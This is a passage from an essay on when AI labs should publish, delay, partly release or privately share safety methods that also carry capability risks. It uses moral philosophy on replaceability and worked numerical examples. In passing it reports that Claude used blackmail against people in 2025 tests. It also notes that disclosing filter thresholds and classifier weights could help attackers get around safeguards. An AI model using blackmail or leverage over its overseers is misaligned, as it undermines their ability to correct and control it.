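Some safety researchers worry that companies hold back safety work for commercial reasons. A lab may want to remain the only one advertising a certain safeguard, or it may fear bad publicity. Anthropic got hostile headlines in 2025 after reporting that Claude had used blackmail in tests, although other companies' models had similar problems. According to press reports that year, Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

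When labs keep safety work secret, several teams may spend time and computing power on the same problem, and some labs will train stronger models without safeguards that already exist. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Much unpublished work is probably unfinished or too minor to write up.

A short gap isn't a reason to withhold a safety method, though a lab can use it to excuse secrecy as easily as publication. Withholding the method may do little harm if rivals would soon find it themselves. But if the method has no capability side effect, the harm term in the formula is zero, so even a one-month gap favors sharing it unless writing it up takes more effort than the month is worth.

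### Does "someone else will" excuse everyone?

Politicians have used the same argument to defend arms sales. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses their claim that supplying an oppressive government does no harm if another country would have supplied it anyway. After the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on protesters in 2014, Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, said the police could buy it from the United States. But an American politician could have said the same about Britain, and then nobody would be responsible.

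The philosopher Derek Parfit takes up this problem in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference by itself, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

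Publication can work in the same way. Suppose two labs publish the same method on the same day, and a rival would otherwise have needed 24 months on average to find it. Together the papers save the rival about 23 months, but each lab can truthfully say that its own paper saved none, because the rival would have learned the method from the other. If the chance of adoption is 0.25, each month saved does more harm than good, and the two papers together have a net value of −5.8.

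Parfit counts someone as part of a group that does harm, though, only if that person belongs to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting differently. In another of his cases, X has already given a man a fatal dose of poison. Y then does something that saves another person's life but kills the poisoned man painlessly, a few minutes before he would have died. Parfit blames only X, because the man would have died whatever Y did.

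This helps a lab decide which rediscoveries to count. If the rival's own researchers will find the method next month, the other labs couldn't prevent that by agreeing to stay silent, so all of them can legitimately take it into account. If the rival would learn the method only from another lab's paper, the labs that might publish are in the position of the two gunmen. The earlier calculation therefore gave one answer that counted a third party's likely publication and another that left it out.

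MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, treats replaceability as a factual matter that depends on who the replacement is. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and their replacement would have saved nine, the doctor saves one extra life a week. A lab should likewise compare its paper with the one that would appear in its place. Another group might publish only the profitable use two months later, leaving rivals to find the safe use after ten. If rivals can apply either use immediately, this is the case in the table with a net value of +13. A more careful group might share only the safe use, in which case publishing the whole method would look worse.

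Some people would refuse to do something they oppose even if someone else would do it anyway. MacAskill discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, who is offered a job making chemical weapons. If George turns it down, someone more enthusiastic will take it. Williams thought George's deep opposition to such weapons was still a strong reason to refuse, and MacAskill accepts this for the sake of argument. A lab founded on a promise not to speed up AI might feel the same way about publishing a paper, even if publishing it would make no difference to the pace of AI.

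Treating replaceability as a fact also means checking it. Christensen lists what an arms exporter would have to know, including how much other suppliers can deliver, when, at what price, and whether their governments might refuse a license. He argues that an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence seems to act wrongly even if the sale turns out to make no difference. A lab that publishes without estimating the gap acts in much the same way, even if the gap turns out to be short.

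Christensen also criticizes British export licenses that set no limit on quantity, because a government that doesn't know how much it has allowed companies to sell can't claim that the sales make no difference. Publishing a method similarly sets no limit on how many people read about it. A lab may have good evidence that its closest competitor is two months from finding the method, but none about the hundreds of other groups that will read the paper.

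### Between secrecy and publication

A lab can also delay publication, leave out some details, or share the method privately. Each option helps mainly when it shortens the capability gap more than the safety gap.

| Option | Capability gap | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Shrinks quickly if rivals are already looking for the capability | Shrinks slowly if they are neglecting the safe use |
| Partial release | Shrinks if the profitable use needs the missing part | Stays the same if the safe use doesn't need it |
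| Private sharing | Zero for rivals left out, unless the method leaks | Zero for rivals left out, unless the method leaks |
| Release once another group publishes | Close to zero | Close to zero, unless the other group left out the safe use |

If rivals would find both uses in 12 months on average and could rebuild the method in one month, a six-month embargo cuts both gaps from 11.0 months to 6.7. The embargo therefore loses about 40% of the value if sharing is worthwhile, and prevents only about 40% of the harm if sharing is harmful.

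Delay works much better when the capability is dangerous and rivals are about to find it. The rival in the earlier example would find the profitable use in 3 months on average and the safe use in 24. If the capability does 20 units of harm a month instead of 1, publishing immediately has a net value of −8.5. After six months, the expected capability gap has fallen from 2.15 months to 0.29, while the safety gap has fallen only from 23.0 to 17.9, so waiting until then has a net value of +21. The lab should update its estimate before it lifts the embargo.

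Partial release is possible only if the method can be divided. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how companies could disclose their safeguards to outside evaluators at several levels of detail. At the lowest level, evaluators get a general list of safety mechanisms. At the highest, they may also get the thresholds of the company's filters, the weights of its classifiers and its safety training data. More detail allows better testing, but it could also help attackers get past the safeguards, a risk that the net-value formula leaves out.

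When sharing a method with a rival, the lab should leave out details that only the profitable use requires. Suppose the rival would find either use independently in 12 months on average, and leaving out those details means it needs six months to rebuild the profitable use instead of one. The capability gap falls from 11.0 months to 7.3, and the net value rises from +5.5 to +9.3. If the safe use needs the missing details just as much, the net value falls to +3.6 instead. With inoculation prompting, it would be almost impossible to separate the details each use needs, because the same short instruction produces both effects.

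Private sharing lets a lab choose recipients that will use the method for safety. Suppose there are four rivals, each with a five-month gap for both uses. One is careful and has a 0.9 chance of adopting the safe use, while the other three each have a 0.1 chance. Sharing with the careful rival is worth +8.5, and sharing with each of the others is worth −3.5. Publication reaches all four, so its net value is −2. Sharing only with the careful rival would still be worth about +5 even with a 30% chance that the method immediately leaked to the other three.

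Soares, who supports interpretability research but thinks some of it will eventually have to be private, likes the idea of a network across organizations whose members share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. But academics and newcomers outside the network couldn't build on its ideas or notice mistakes in them, and a lab might find it hard to tell whether members were keeping their promise.

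Ding finds another possible advantage of private channels in his model of safety warnings. When labs can report a danger confidentially as well as publicly, some of the leading labs do so confidentially. Each public warning is then much less likely to make rivals speed up, although they infer just as much from it about the sender's progress. The model covers warnings rather than methods, so it is only suggestive here.

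By sharing privately, the lab can also set conditions, which it can't do by publishing. For example, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch could require members to use a shared method for safety. Suppose the rival would have found the method in two months and could apply it immediately. Suppose also that the requirement raises its chance of adopting the safe use from 0.5 to 0.8. Having the method two months early is worth only +1. The higher chance of adoption is worth 0.9 a month for as long as the method stays useful, or 54 over five years.
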